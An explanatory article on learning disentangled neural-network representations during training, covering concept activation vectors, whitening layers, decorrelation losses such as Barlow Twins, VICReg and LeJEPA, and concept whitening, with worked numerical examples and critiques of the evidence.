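# Learning disentangled representations during training: whitening layers, metadata and supervised or unsupervised factor separation

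## Separating concepts during training rather than afterwards

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier starts with pixel values and ends with a score for each class, but nobody specifies the numbers in between. Disentangled representation learning tries to make those numbers represent different concepts separately, so that whatever responds to beards in a photograph does not also respond to neckties. Researchers can impose this separation during training, or they can search for it in a trained network, which is called post-hoc analysis.

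### Representations, concepts and directions

We can split a network in two at any layer. The front half, Φ, turns an input x into a list of activations z = Φ(x), and the back half, g, turns z into the output. The list z is the input's representation at that layer, and the space of all possible lists is the latent space. If the layer has 512 units, z has 512 entries and the latent space has 512 dimensions. The back half receives only z, so two inputs with the same z produce the same output.

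A concept is a property that people can name and label, such as "striped" or "beard". Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, note that researchers have looked for concepts in single units, directions and subspaces. If the concept is a unit, one entry of the vector z goes up when the concept is present. If it is a direction, detecting it takes a weighted sum v·z of many entries. A subspace is spanned by several directions, which suits a property like colour that one number cannot describe.

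A single unit in a neural network often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a well-known example from an ordinary image network, where the pictures that most strongly activate one unit show both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

Directions are more flexible, and the standard way to find one is the concept activation vector (CAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (only 30 in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records z for each photograph. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of z values. The CAV is the vector v perpendicular to that boundary, pointing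 toward the striped side.

The analyst can then use v to test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The method computes how fast the zebra score rises when z moves a tiny step along v, which is the dot product of the score's gradient and v. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive.

### What entanglement looks like

CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, is a common place to see concepts run together. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), and each image carries 40 yes-or-no labels. Erogullari and colleagues fitted a CAV for every label and compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.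 "Beard" and "necktie" came out pointing in similar directions. So did "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open", while "mustache" and "makeup" pointed away from each other. (Strictly, CelebA has a label "No Beard", so the beard direction is that one turned round.)

When the same researchers moved an image generator's encoding of a face along the "necktie" direction, the face gained a necktie, but also a mustache and eyeglasses. Directions that they had forced to be at right angles to each other caused less of this unwanted change.

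*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the labels, reports that "Wearing Necktie" correlates with "Male" at 0.330 but with the facial-hair labels at only 0.060 to 0.103. Beards and neckties do appear in the same photographs, which is the usual explanation for the link between them, but the correlation is weak. They are probably linked because both mark pictures of men.

An invented example shows how a weak correlation can produce strongly aligned directions. Suppose half the faces are men, and only men have beards or neckties. Among men, 40% have a beard and 10% wear a necktie, independently of each other. Across all the faces, the correlation between beard and necktie is then about 0.11. Suppose also that the layer separates the concepts perfectly, with one unit each for "male", "necktie" and "beard", and that each unit is either 0 or 1. The variant of the CAV that Erogullari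 and colleagues use as their baseline is essentially the difference between the average z with the concept and the average z without it. In the order male, necktie, beard, that difference is (0.53, 1, 0.21) for "necktie" and (0.63, 0.06, 1) for "beard". The cosine similarity between the two is 0.44, and it rises to 0.68 if the "male" unit is twice as strong.

Fitted directions can therefore be entangled even when the units are not. In this noise-free case, the original kind of linear classifier would have found the necktie unit exactly. When two CAVs point the same way, either the network or the fitting procedure may have mixed the concepts.

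*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) reported this pattern before the CAV was introduced. It used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few latent variables and learns to rebuild the image from them. The direction for the CelebA attribute "Attractive" correlated positively with makeup and negatively with "Male", while "Smiling" correlated with almost no other attribute.

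Researchers can't control how strongly concepts are correlated in celebrity photographs. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset where they could, using images of simple shapes with a chosen colour and texture. They trained models on three versions of it. In the first, every combination was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, triangles were the only shape that could be red, and the CAVs showed a small positive association. In the third, red and triangle occurred only together, and the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as "red" was to itself.

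They then tested an explanation against a known truth. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, yet "red" got a high TCAV score for that class in the model trained on data in which only triangles were red. That model classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it was probably not using red at all, and the explanation was wrong. The "red" CAV also pointed away from "blue" and "green", since a shape can have only one colour, so it represented "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red".

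### Uncorrelated, independent, or matched to a name

People use "disentangled" for three different properties, and a layer can have one without the others.

Two units a and b are uncorrelated if their covariance, E[ab] − E[a]E[b], is zero, where E means the average over the data. No straight line then predicts one from the other better than a constant does. The units are statistically independent if knowing a leaves the whole distribution of b unchanged, that is, if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). They match named factors if, for example, a increases with what a person would call beards and b with what a person would call neckties.

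Independence is a stricter condition than zero covariance. Suppose one unit, x, is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second unit is x². Their product is x³, and the averages of x and x³ are both zero, so the covariance is zero. But x completely determines x². The same is true for any x distributed symmetrically around zero, as long as these averages exist and x² varies.

Mutual information can detect dependence that covariance misses. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty in x². Zero correlation does imply independence when variables are jointly Gaussian (roughly, bell-shaped together), but nothing in ordinary training makes a layer's activations Gaussian.

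Neither property gives a unit a meaning. Two units can be perfectly independent and still track things nobody has a word for. A worse problem is that real factors are often not independent. Rudin and colleagues give the example of beds and lamps, which tend to appear in the same rooms, and suggest this as one reason why methods that rely on independence have struggled with whole scenes. In CelebA, the labels "Male" and "Wearing Necktie" correlate at 0.33, so two units that reproduced them exactly would have to correlate at 0.33 as well. If training forced that correlation to zero, at least one of the units would no longer match its label exactly.

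Two perpendicular directions in an ordinary layer can still give correlated readings. If Σ is the layer's covariance matrix, the readings along directions u and v have covariance uᵀΣv. This equals u·v for all u and v only when Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that every unit has variance one and no two units correlate.

### Two families of methods

Erogullari and colleagues distinguish methods that act before or during training from post-hoc ones. In this context, "pre-training" means before or during training, not the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

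They list three kinds of method in the first family. Whitening layers constrain a layer's activations so that its units do not correlate. Other methods use metadata, meaning recorded facts about a sample such as which laboratory measured it, to keep relevant features apart from biases. The third kind learns a disentangled representation of the factors in the data, with labels (supervised) or without (unsupervised). They class their own method as post-hoc, along with extensions of older statistical tools like principal component analysis. The groups overlap somewhat. For example, concept whitening is a whitening layer that ties chosen axes to labelled concepts, but it needs labelled examples, and Rudin and colleagues file it under supervised disentanglement.

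What the training-time methods have in common is easier to see in a formula. Rudin and colleagues write interpretable learning in general as

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, dataᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

where f is the model, n is the number of examples, and C sets how much task performance one is willing to trade for a smaller penalty. A whitening layer is a constraint. A term that punishes mutual information between two parts of a representation is a penalty. Post-hoc methods leave this problem alone and start from its solution.

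### Is it worth changing the training?

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) gives the main argument for separating concepts during training. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but does not reward a tidy latent space. A concept activation vector (CAV) is useful if the examples of a concept sit in one region that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, and if the direction towards that region is specific to that concept. A network may meet these conditions, but since it wasn't trained to meet them, there is no particular reason to expect that it will.

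Separating concepts after training can fail in two ways. First, the cloud of activations may lie far from the origin. For example, the vectors from the origin to concepts centred at (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, although they are exact opposites once the midpoint is subtracted. Batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each unit to mean zero and variance one, easily corrects this by recentring the cloud. Second, the cloud may be long and thin because units are correlated, in which case two unrelated concepts on the same side of it will point in much the same direction. Batch normalization does not remove these correlations.

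Rudin and colleagues' condition for disentanglement is that all the signal about a concept in a layer passes through the unit assigned to it. They point out that a CAV with high accuracy shows that information about the concept is available along v, but not whether v also responds to other things or whether the same information is also elsewhere in the layer. Their argument does not show that post-hoc analysis is hopeless.

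The evidence is mixed and varies by concept. Nicolson and colleagues could fit CAVs for "striped" in a standard image network with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. In a network for diagnosing melanoma, CAVs for the clinical concepts reached only 50–65% against random images, where chance is 50%, and 60–75% against images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. CAVs for rulers and dark corners in the photographs, which have no medical meaning, reached 80–90%. The researchers suspect that these are easier to pick up. It is also possible that the network never learned the clinical concepts, in which case no post-hoc method could have found them.

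One argument against separating concepts during training is that, as Kim and colleagues point out, people who already have a working network may need substantial resources to switch to an inherently interpretable model. A CAV, by contrast, needs no retraining and can test a concept that nobody had thought of when training began. Kim and colleagues also regard overlapping directions as natural and expected, such as the CAVs for "brown hair" and "black hair", which are far from perpendicular. Nicolson and colleagues say something similar about "blue" and "sky". If two concepts are correlated in the world, that correlation is useful information, and training a network to separate them could remove it.

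Labelling also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to choose the concepts and find examples of each. The choice can be wrong. Rudin and colleagues report that the attributes in a skin-lesion dataset may have lacked the key concept that the model used to judge malignancy. Continuous properties such as age need a cut-off before they can serve as yes-or-no concepts. Separating 500 units in a layer would mean loading examples of 500 concepts during training, and the supervised methods that Rudin and colleagues survey handle at most one layer at a time. Concept whitening also leaves a group of units unconstrained so that they can represent whatever the chosen concepts do not cover.

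Accuracy and computing time seem to be smaller worries, at least for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues report that after they swapped a concept whitening layer into a trained network, one more epoch of training (one pass through the data) gave accuracy on par with the original. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Zhi Chen and Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both works, so the two claims are not independent support for each other. But if one extra epoch is enough, retraining time is a weak objection to this particular method, which leaves the effort of obtaining labels as the main objection.

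## Whitening layers and decorrelation penalties

Whitening is a linear transformation that gives a layer's activations mean zero, variance one and no correlation between units. It rounds out the long, thin cloud of activations in which unrelated concepts seem to point the same way. If μ is the mean of the activations z and Σ is their covariance matrix, the whitened activations are

ẑ = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

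The covariance of ẑ is WΣWᵀ, and the condition on W makes this the identity matrix.

Batch normalization leaves correlations between units in place because it normalizes each unit separately. For a unit x with mean μ and variance σ², it computes γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which two units are almost perfectly correlated. All the points then lie close to a line, and they still do after each unit is standardized.

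To find W, we can start from the eigendecomposition Σ = DΛDᵀ. The columns of D are perpendicular directions along which the readings do not correlate, and Λ lists the variance along each of them. ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") uses

W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ

This rotates the cloud onto those directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the cloud back.

### A two-unit example

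Suppose two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Batch normalization can't remove the correlation, because both variances are already 1. The activations have variance 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). ZCA whitening divides their components along these directions by √1.8 and √0.2 respectively, which gives W ≈ [[1.49, −0.75], [−0.75, 1.49]].

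If the centres of two concepts are at (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), measured from the mean, their cosine similarity is 0.88. W moves them to about (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), which reduces the similarity to 0.28.

Whitening can also make orthogonal concepts nearly opposite. Concepts centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, have a cosine of −0.8 after whitening. The two units usually rise together in this cloud, so a concept that raises only one of them is unusual, and two concepts that each raise a different unit point in nearly opposite directions relative to how the data vary.

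*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions in a language model's activations by their whitened cosine, uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)), which is the ordinary cosine after whitening. In a model with three billion parameters, this cosine falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. The covariance Σ at each layer is estimated from only 600 prompts, with 0.001 added to every diagonal entry so that the matrix has an inverse. Hidden states in models of this size usually have more than 2,000 entries, so the prompts show no variation in most directions, and the result may depend a lot on the added constant.

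### Whitening during training

Whitening a hidden layer is harder than whitening a fixed dataset because the layer's activations change with every weight update. Earlier methods estimated W from time to time and treated it as fixed in between, which could make training unstable. Huang and colleagues instead compute μ and Σ from each mini-batch, the small set of examples that the network processes between updates. They also differentiate through the whole calculation, so the gradient accounts for how each activation affects W.

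The choice of W affects how well a network trains. PCA whitening uses W = Λ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, which leaves out the final rotation back and orders the outputs by variance. When two directions have similar variances, their order can flip between batches, so the same image's values appear in different positions. The paper calls this stochastic axis swapping. On handwritten digits, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as badly as random guessing, while one with ZCA whitening trained much better than one without whitening.

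Cholesky whitening avoids the eigendecomposition by factoring Σ as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above the diagonal, and using W = L⁻¹. In the two-unit example, the first unit, a, stays the same and the second, b, becomes (b − 0.8a)/0.6. This is the part of b that cannot be predicted linearly from a, rescaled to variance one. The result depends on the order of the units. Chen and colleagues credit Siarohin and colleagues with a differentiable version in 2018.

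All of these methods have to estimate many variances and covariances from little data. A layer of 512 units has 131,328 of them. The 2018 paper therefore splits the units into groups, usually of 16, and whitens within each group, which takes less computation but leaves correlations between groups. In its tests on face images, networks with groups of intermediate size trained faster than those with full whitening or plain batch normalization.

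Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, replaced the eigendecomposition, which is slow on graphics processors, with a few matrix multiplications. Their method, IterNorm, divides Σ by its trace (the sum of the units' variances) to get Σ_N. It then starts from P₀ = I and repeats

Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N)

for T steps, usually five. The whitening matrix is P_T divided by the square root of the trace. The division at the start keeps every eigenvalue of Σ_N between 0 and 1, which the iteration needs in order to converge.

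In the two-unit example, the eigenvalues of Σ_N are 0.9 and 0.1. After one step, the variance is 0.99 along the long axis of the cloud but only 0.21 along the short axis, which takes five steps to reach 0.995. In a wide layer, most directions are like the short axis. By the same formula, a direction with average variance reaches only 0.11 after five steps in a layer of 512 units, and 0.59 in a group of 64. A learned scale can correct this if all directions fall short equally, but they generally don't, so some correlation remains.

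Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because directions with little variance may be mostly noise. Their image classifier had clearly higher test error with T = 7 than with fewer steps. They also measured how much the result varied when the same example was normalized in many random batches. Full whitening produced much more variation than batch normalization when there were many dimensions, and IterNorm produced less than full whitening.

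After training, a network may have to classify a single image, with no batch from which to compute a mean and covariance, so both methods use running averages of μ and W kept during training. The activations at test time are then only approximately white, even if every training batch was exactly white. Fixing W in advance also gives only approximate whitening. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) whitens the hidden states of a language model with a covariance estimated once from training text, and notes that this does not guarantee identity covariance in every mini-batch, or for the questions as opposed to the answers.

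Whitening adds a moderate amount of computing time during training. For 64 units, one forward and backward pass took 7.4 milliseconds with five-step IterNorm and 15.9 with the eigendecomposition, compared with 5.7 for an optimized convolution, the standard operation in image networks. After training, W is constant and can be merged into a neighbouring convolution, so it adds no computation at test time. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) instead learns to decorrelate each layer alongside the main task, without computing the ZCA matrix.

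The gains in accuracy were small but fairly consistent. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, replacing one early batch normalization layer with IterNorm in a 50-layer network cut the error from 23.95% to 23.28%. Adding a second IterNorm layer just before the final classifier cut it to 22.91%. The experiments tested speed and accuracy, not whether the whitened units were easier to interpret.

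### Penalizing correlation in the loss

Self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, uses decorrelation for a different reason. In a common version for images, the network receives two altered views of the same picture, such as two crops, and learns to give them similar representations. It could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same representation, a failure called collapse. Whitening prevents collapse because identical representations have no variance to rescale.

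Ermolov and colleagues whitened the representations directly in a 2021 method called W-MSE. *More Synergy, Less Redundancy* (2023) describes this as hard whitening, and contrasts it with the soft whitening of *Barlow Twins* (2021), which adds a penalty to the loss. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in the first view and unit j in the second, the Barlow Twins loss is

Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

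The first sum is small when each unit gives the same reading for both views, and the second when different units do not correlate.

*VICReg* (2021) separates these goals into three loss terms. The first is the squared distance between the two views' representations, the second penalizes any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1, and the third penalizes the squared covariances between different units. VICReg computes these covariances within each view, whereas Barlow Twins computes correlations across the two views. Since VICReg does not penalize standard deviations above 1, a layer can minimize the loss without being exactly white.

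A penalty is easier to add than a whitening layer, but it has to be balanced against the other terms in the loss. Huang and colleagues (2018) noted that decorrelation penalties often slow training, probably because the network only satisfies them late. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes how Barlow Twins applies its loss to the output of a projector, a small extra network on top of the encoder. Researchers usually discard the projector after training and keep the encoder, whose units may still be correlated and therefore harder to interpret.

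Both losses use only pairwise relationships between units. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) tries to overcome this limit by penalizing higher-order redundancy. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, use an X-shaped cloud of points to show how much dependence covariance can miss. Such a cloud can be made by drawing one unit, a, from a standard normal distribution and setting the other, b, to a or −a with equal probability. Each unit is then Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but a still determines b up to its sign.

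LeJEPA therefore pushes the whole distribution towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. It relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, which implies that a distribution is a standard Gaussian if its projection onto every line is a standard normal. At each step, LeJEPA projects the representations onto a set of random directions (1,024 is the recommended number) and applies a penalty, called SIGReg, for departing from a standard normal distribution. With enough directions, replacing SIGReg's test with one that checks only the mean and standard deviation recovers VICReg. In principle SIGReg goes further than whitening, because uncorrelated units are also independent if they are jointly Gaussian.

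Balestriero and LeCun justify this target with a worst-case argument. They prove that for any stretched cloud, there is some task on which a regularized linear classifier will be more biased than on a round cloud with the same total variance. A round cloud is therefore the safe choice when nobody knows what the representation will be used for. LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on top of the frozen network.

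Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the method and the target. They built batches of 256 representations that varied in only 48 of their 64 dimensions, then adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. All of the batches passed SIGReg's statistical test for being Gaussian, and 90% passed even when only 32 dimensions varied. Larger batches helped, but more random directions did not.

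Das and Chaudhari also found that LeJEPA's trained representations were not isotropic. Ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, had shorter vectors. The other half of the loss encourages this, because shortening those vectors reduces the distance between views. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. When they replaced SIGReg with penalties that enforced the right distributions of length and direction, as well as independence between the two, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 78.92% to 79.98%. Dropping the independence penalty raised it further, to 81.00%. This is one setting, and they are promoting their own alternative, but the result counts against the idea that more independence always makes a better representation.

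### Whitening before a sparse autoencoder

Recent work on language models mostly whitens the activations of already trained models. One use is to prepare data for a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few of its many learned features. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models. They used PCA whitening, which is harmless here because they computed the whitening matrix W once and kept it fixed, so the axes could not swap.

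For autoencoders that use a penalty to keep activations sparse, whitening improved every interpretability score measured. The score for removing spurious correlations, such as one between gender and profession, rose from 0.176 to 0.271. The score for disrupting one class without disturbing others rose from 0.021 to 0.098, which the paper reports as a 372% improvement. But for Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations, neither score changed significantly. Even without whitening, Top-K autoencoders scored 0.311 and 0.141, higher than the whitened autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. Whitening seems to have compensated for a weakness of the penalty-based design more than it found better features in general.

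The more convincing gain is in how accurately a single feature could classify text, which rose by about 0.055 for both types. But the autoencoders reconstructed the original activations slightly less well, explaining about four percentage points less of the variance. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones.

Other work points to the same problem. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened the 4,096-dimensional hidden states of Llama-2-7B to choose training examples, and got the best results when it kept only 768 dimensions. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) found that whitening with a covariance estimated from a limited number of sampled completions shrank the features of the correct answer. This weakened the training signal until the method rescaled them.

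### Why whitening cannot name an axis

Even perfect whitening does not determine the axes. If Q is a rotation, QᵀW meets the same condition as W, because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW. The ZCA and Cholesky matrices for the two-unit example differ by such a rotation, and both give the two concept centres a cosine of 0.28. A layer therefore has infinitely many whitened versions, and in most of them each unit is a blend of all the others.

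ZCA is the whitening transform that changes the activations least. If the units already had meanings, ZCA would preserve them as closely as whitening can, but not exactly. Suppose two standardized units reproduced the CelebA labels "Male" and "Wearing Necktie", which correlate at about 0.33. ZCA would turn the necktie unit into roughly 1.04 × necktie − 0.18 × male. The unit's meaning would change only slightly, since it would still correlate with the necktie label at 0.99, but a man wearing a necktie would now get a lower value than a woman wearing one. If the two labels had correlated at 0.8, the new unit's correlation with the necktie label would have dropped to 0.89.

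A Gaussian target doesn't determine the axes either, because an isotropic Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. The X-shaped cloud does have distinct axes, and rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into a plus sign, with only one unit active at a time. But both orientations satisfy the whitening constraint, and for general nonlinear networks even full independence does not identify the true factors. Concept whitening uses labelled examples to learn the rotation Q that aligns chosen axes with chosen concepts.

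## Concept whitening: tying each axis to a labelled concept

A concept whitening layer computes Qᵀψ(z). Here ψ(z) = W(z − μ) is the whitened representation, and Q is the learned rotation, an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I). Column qⱼ of Q is the axis for concept j.

Chen and colleagues use a separate dataset for each concept, such as a folder of airplane pictures for "airplane". No image needs both a concept label and a label for the main task. In the main experiments, the network classified scenes in Places365, a set of photographs with categories such as "airfield" and "bedroom". The concepts came from MS COCO, which has 80 kinds of object with boxes drawn around them. The researchers cropped the pictures to these boxes, so an "airplane" picture shows little besides the airplane.

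### Learning the rotation

Q should make each concept's pictures read as high as possible, on average, on that concept's own axis:

maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σₓ qⱼᵀψ(Φ(x)), subject to QᵀQ = I

The inner sum runs over the nⱼ pictures of concept j. If mⱼ is the average of their whitened representations, the whole objective is Σⱼ qⱼᵀmⱼ. The best axis for a single concept points in the direction of its average, but when there are several concepts the axes must stay perpendicular, so they may not all line up with their averages.

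In the earlier two-unit whitening example, ZCA moves the centres of the two concepts to about (1.04, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.04), and no rotation improves on this. Cholesky whitening moves the same centres to about (1, −0.33) and (0.6, 0.87). The best rotation Q then turns the axes by 27 degrees, giving the same coordinates as ZCA. Each centre still has a coordinate of 0.15 on the other concept's axis, because a rotation can't change the angle between the two centres.

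Chen and colleagues note that problems of this general type are NP-hard, and they use gradient steps instead of looking for an exact solution. (When the activations are fixed and the objective is a plain average, as above, a singular value decomposition does give the exact answer. Gradient steps still make sense, since the activations keep changing during training.) An ordinary gradient step would leave the axes no longer perpendicular, so they use the Cayley transform:

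A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient of the negated objective. Column j of G is −mⱼ, or zero if axis j has no concept. Since Aᵀ = −A, the matrix that multiplies Q is a rotation for any η, so Q stays orthogonal. In the Cholesky example, one step with η = 0.5 turns the axes by 26.3 degrees, which is almost the full rotation needed. In practice, a search picks η at each step, and a running average of G smooths out the noise from small batches.

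Training alternates between the two tasks. For 20 batches, the network learns to classify scenes while Q stays fixed. It then processes a batch of pictures for each concept, and only Q changes. The concept pictures therefore never directly train Φ, the part of the network before the layer. Φ learns features that help classify scenes, and the updates to Q search for the best "airplane" axis in Φ's output. An update of Q usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and Chen and colleagues saw no significant slowdown compared with batch normalization.

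In an image network, a unit is a filter that produces a feature map, which has one value for each location in the picture. The objective needs a single number per picture. Averaging the map works well for colours and textures, which are spread over the whole picture, while taking the maximum works better for an object that appears in one place. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues take the maximum within small regions and then average these maxima.

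They tested the choices with the AUC, the chance that a random picture of the concept scores higher on that concept's axis than a random picture of something else. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For "bed", the plain maximum gave 0.589 in the second layer of an 18-layer network and 0.904 in the sixteenth. The plain average gave 0.687 and 0.853, and the compromise gave 0.692 and 0.906.

### Accuracy on scenes

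Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalization layer with concept whitening in each of four standard pretrained image networks, then trained for one more epoch. In each of five runs they picked three of the 80 concepts at random, and they averaged the results over the different layers they replaced. The table gives the share of Places365 test images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

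| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 0.6 points. In ResNet18, accuracy was about 54.0% with concept whitening in the early layers and 53.5% with it in the sixteenth, where the concepts are clearest. Going from three concepts to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The networks with concept whitening seem to have had one more epoch of training than the originals, which might hide a small loss. Even so, there is good evidence that a single concept whitening layer reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for a handful of concepts.

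### Are the concepts further apart?

To measure separation, Chen and colleagues compared pictures by the cosine similarity of their representations. Let d_pq be the average similarity between pictures of concept p and pictures of concept q, and d_pp the average among pictures of p alone. The ratio

d_pq / √(d_pp d_qq)

is near 1 if pictures of different concepts are as similar as pictures of the same concept, and near 0 if the concepts are perpendicular.

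With seven concepts in the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, the average ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. A third network had batch normalization and an additional loss that trained one unit to detect each concept. Its ratio was 0.85, so teaching a layer to recognize concepts does not by itself make the concepts perpendicular. Before the division, the average similarity between different concepts was 0.74 in both networks without whitening and 0.05 with it.

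The labels probably contribute little to this improvement. Rotations leave cosine similarities unchanged, so Q cannot directly affect the ratio, and plain whitening might have done about as well. Chen and colleagues did not test a network with whitening but no rotation, which would have settled the question. Part of the 0.74 may come from the learned shift that batch normalization adds to each unit, since this can move the mean activation away from the origin.

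The same figures imply that the average similarity between pictures of the same concept also fell, from roughly 0.79 to roughly 0.14. Whitening spreads all the pictures out, but it spreads pictures of different concepts further apart than pictures of the same concept.

### What an axis finds in each layer

The AUC is a better test of the labels because it depends on where the axes point. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 14 concepts in two groups of seven, with the layer in eight positions. They compared each concept's axis with three alternatives from standard networks: the concept's CAV, a vector from a related post-hoc method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, and the single filter that detected the concept best. Concept whitening usually had the highest AUC. In the sixteenth layer, it reached 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed".

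The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the CAVs. Chen and colleagues trained each CAV to distinguish cropped objects from random Places365 scenes, then tested it on cropped objects of other kinds. The CAV could partly be detecting that a picture is a close crop, which doesn't help in the test.

In the second layer, the AUC for "airplane" was only 0.818. The ten images that score highest on the "airplane" axis mostly show a white or grey object on a blue background, and many are not airplanes. The "bed" axis responds to warm colours, and the "person" axis responds to a dark background with vertical streaks of light. A layer so close to the pixels cannot represent an airplane, but the objective always returns some axis, so the axis captures the simple feature closest to the concept.

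These results partly depend on how one reduces the feature map to a number. With the plain maximum, the second-layer "bed" axis responds to boundaries between colours instead of warm colours. By the twelfth layer, the "horse" axis responds to what look like horse legs, and by the sixteenth it responds to the horse's body.

Placing the whitening layer at different depths also shows how the network's representation of a single picture changes. A photograph of a bed with blue covers ranks higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reverses in the deeper ones. A sunset ranks high on "bed" in the early layers because of its warm colours, then rises on "airplane" in the deeper ones, perhaps because those layers use sky to detect airplanes.

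Each axis is named for the concept in the pictures the researchers used to set it, but it can also respond to other things. In a deep layer, for example, the umbrella axis also responded to tents, which is reasonable if the scenes contain few umbrellas.

### What the other axes still contain

An axis can rank every picture of a concept above all the others while another axis in the layer carries the same information. Suppose a layer has two units, and the data consist of equal numbers of airplanes at (1.41, 0), beds at (−0.71, 1.22) and people at (−0.71, −1.22). Both units have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated, so the layer is white. The first axis points at the airplanes and has an AUC of 1 for them. The second axis identifies airplanes just as well, because they are the only pictures with a value of 0 on it.

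The AUC test would miss this, since it only asks whether the airplane axis detects airplanes. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, also asked what else each axis can predict. For every pair of concepts i and j, they trained a small nonlinear network to predict the label of concept j from the representation of concept i. The resulting AUCs form a table π. They then did the same with the true labels in place of the learned representations, which shows how well one concept should predict another if they are correlated in the data. The oracle impurity score is the difference between the two tables:

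2‖π(learned) − π(true)‖ / k

where k is the number of concepts and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For two independent concepts, the true table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If each axis predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.95 and the other concept with 0.7, the score is about 0.29.

The researchers also defined a niche impurity score to measure information spread over several axes. They dropped the axes that correlate with a concept above some threshold, tried to predict the concept from the rest, and averaged the AUC over concepts and thresholds.

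They compared concept whitening with several other methods on a synthetic table of numbers and two sets of computer-generated images, using five random seeds each. By the oracle score, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods trained without concept labels. The purest method was the concept bottleneck, a network that computes its output only from predicted concept values. Representing a concept by its whole feature map, rather than reducing the map to one number, made concept whitening more impure.

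This is the most serious evidence against concept whitening. A likely explanation is that a concept bottleneck trains its early layers on the concept labels, whereas concept whitening uses the labels only to rotate what the early layers have already produced. Whitening removes correlations but leaves nonlinear dependence that a small network can detect. The oracle score also rises when an axis fails to predict its own concept, so a high score does not always mean that an axis contains too much information.

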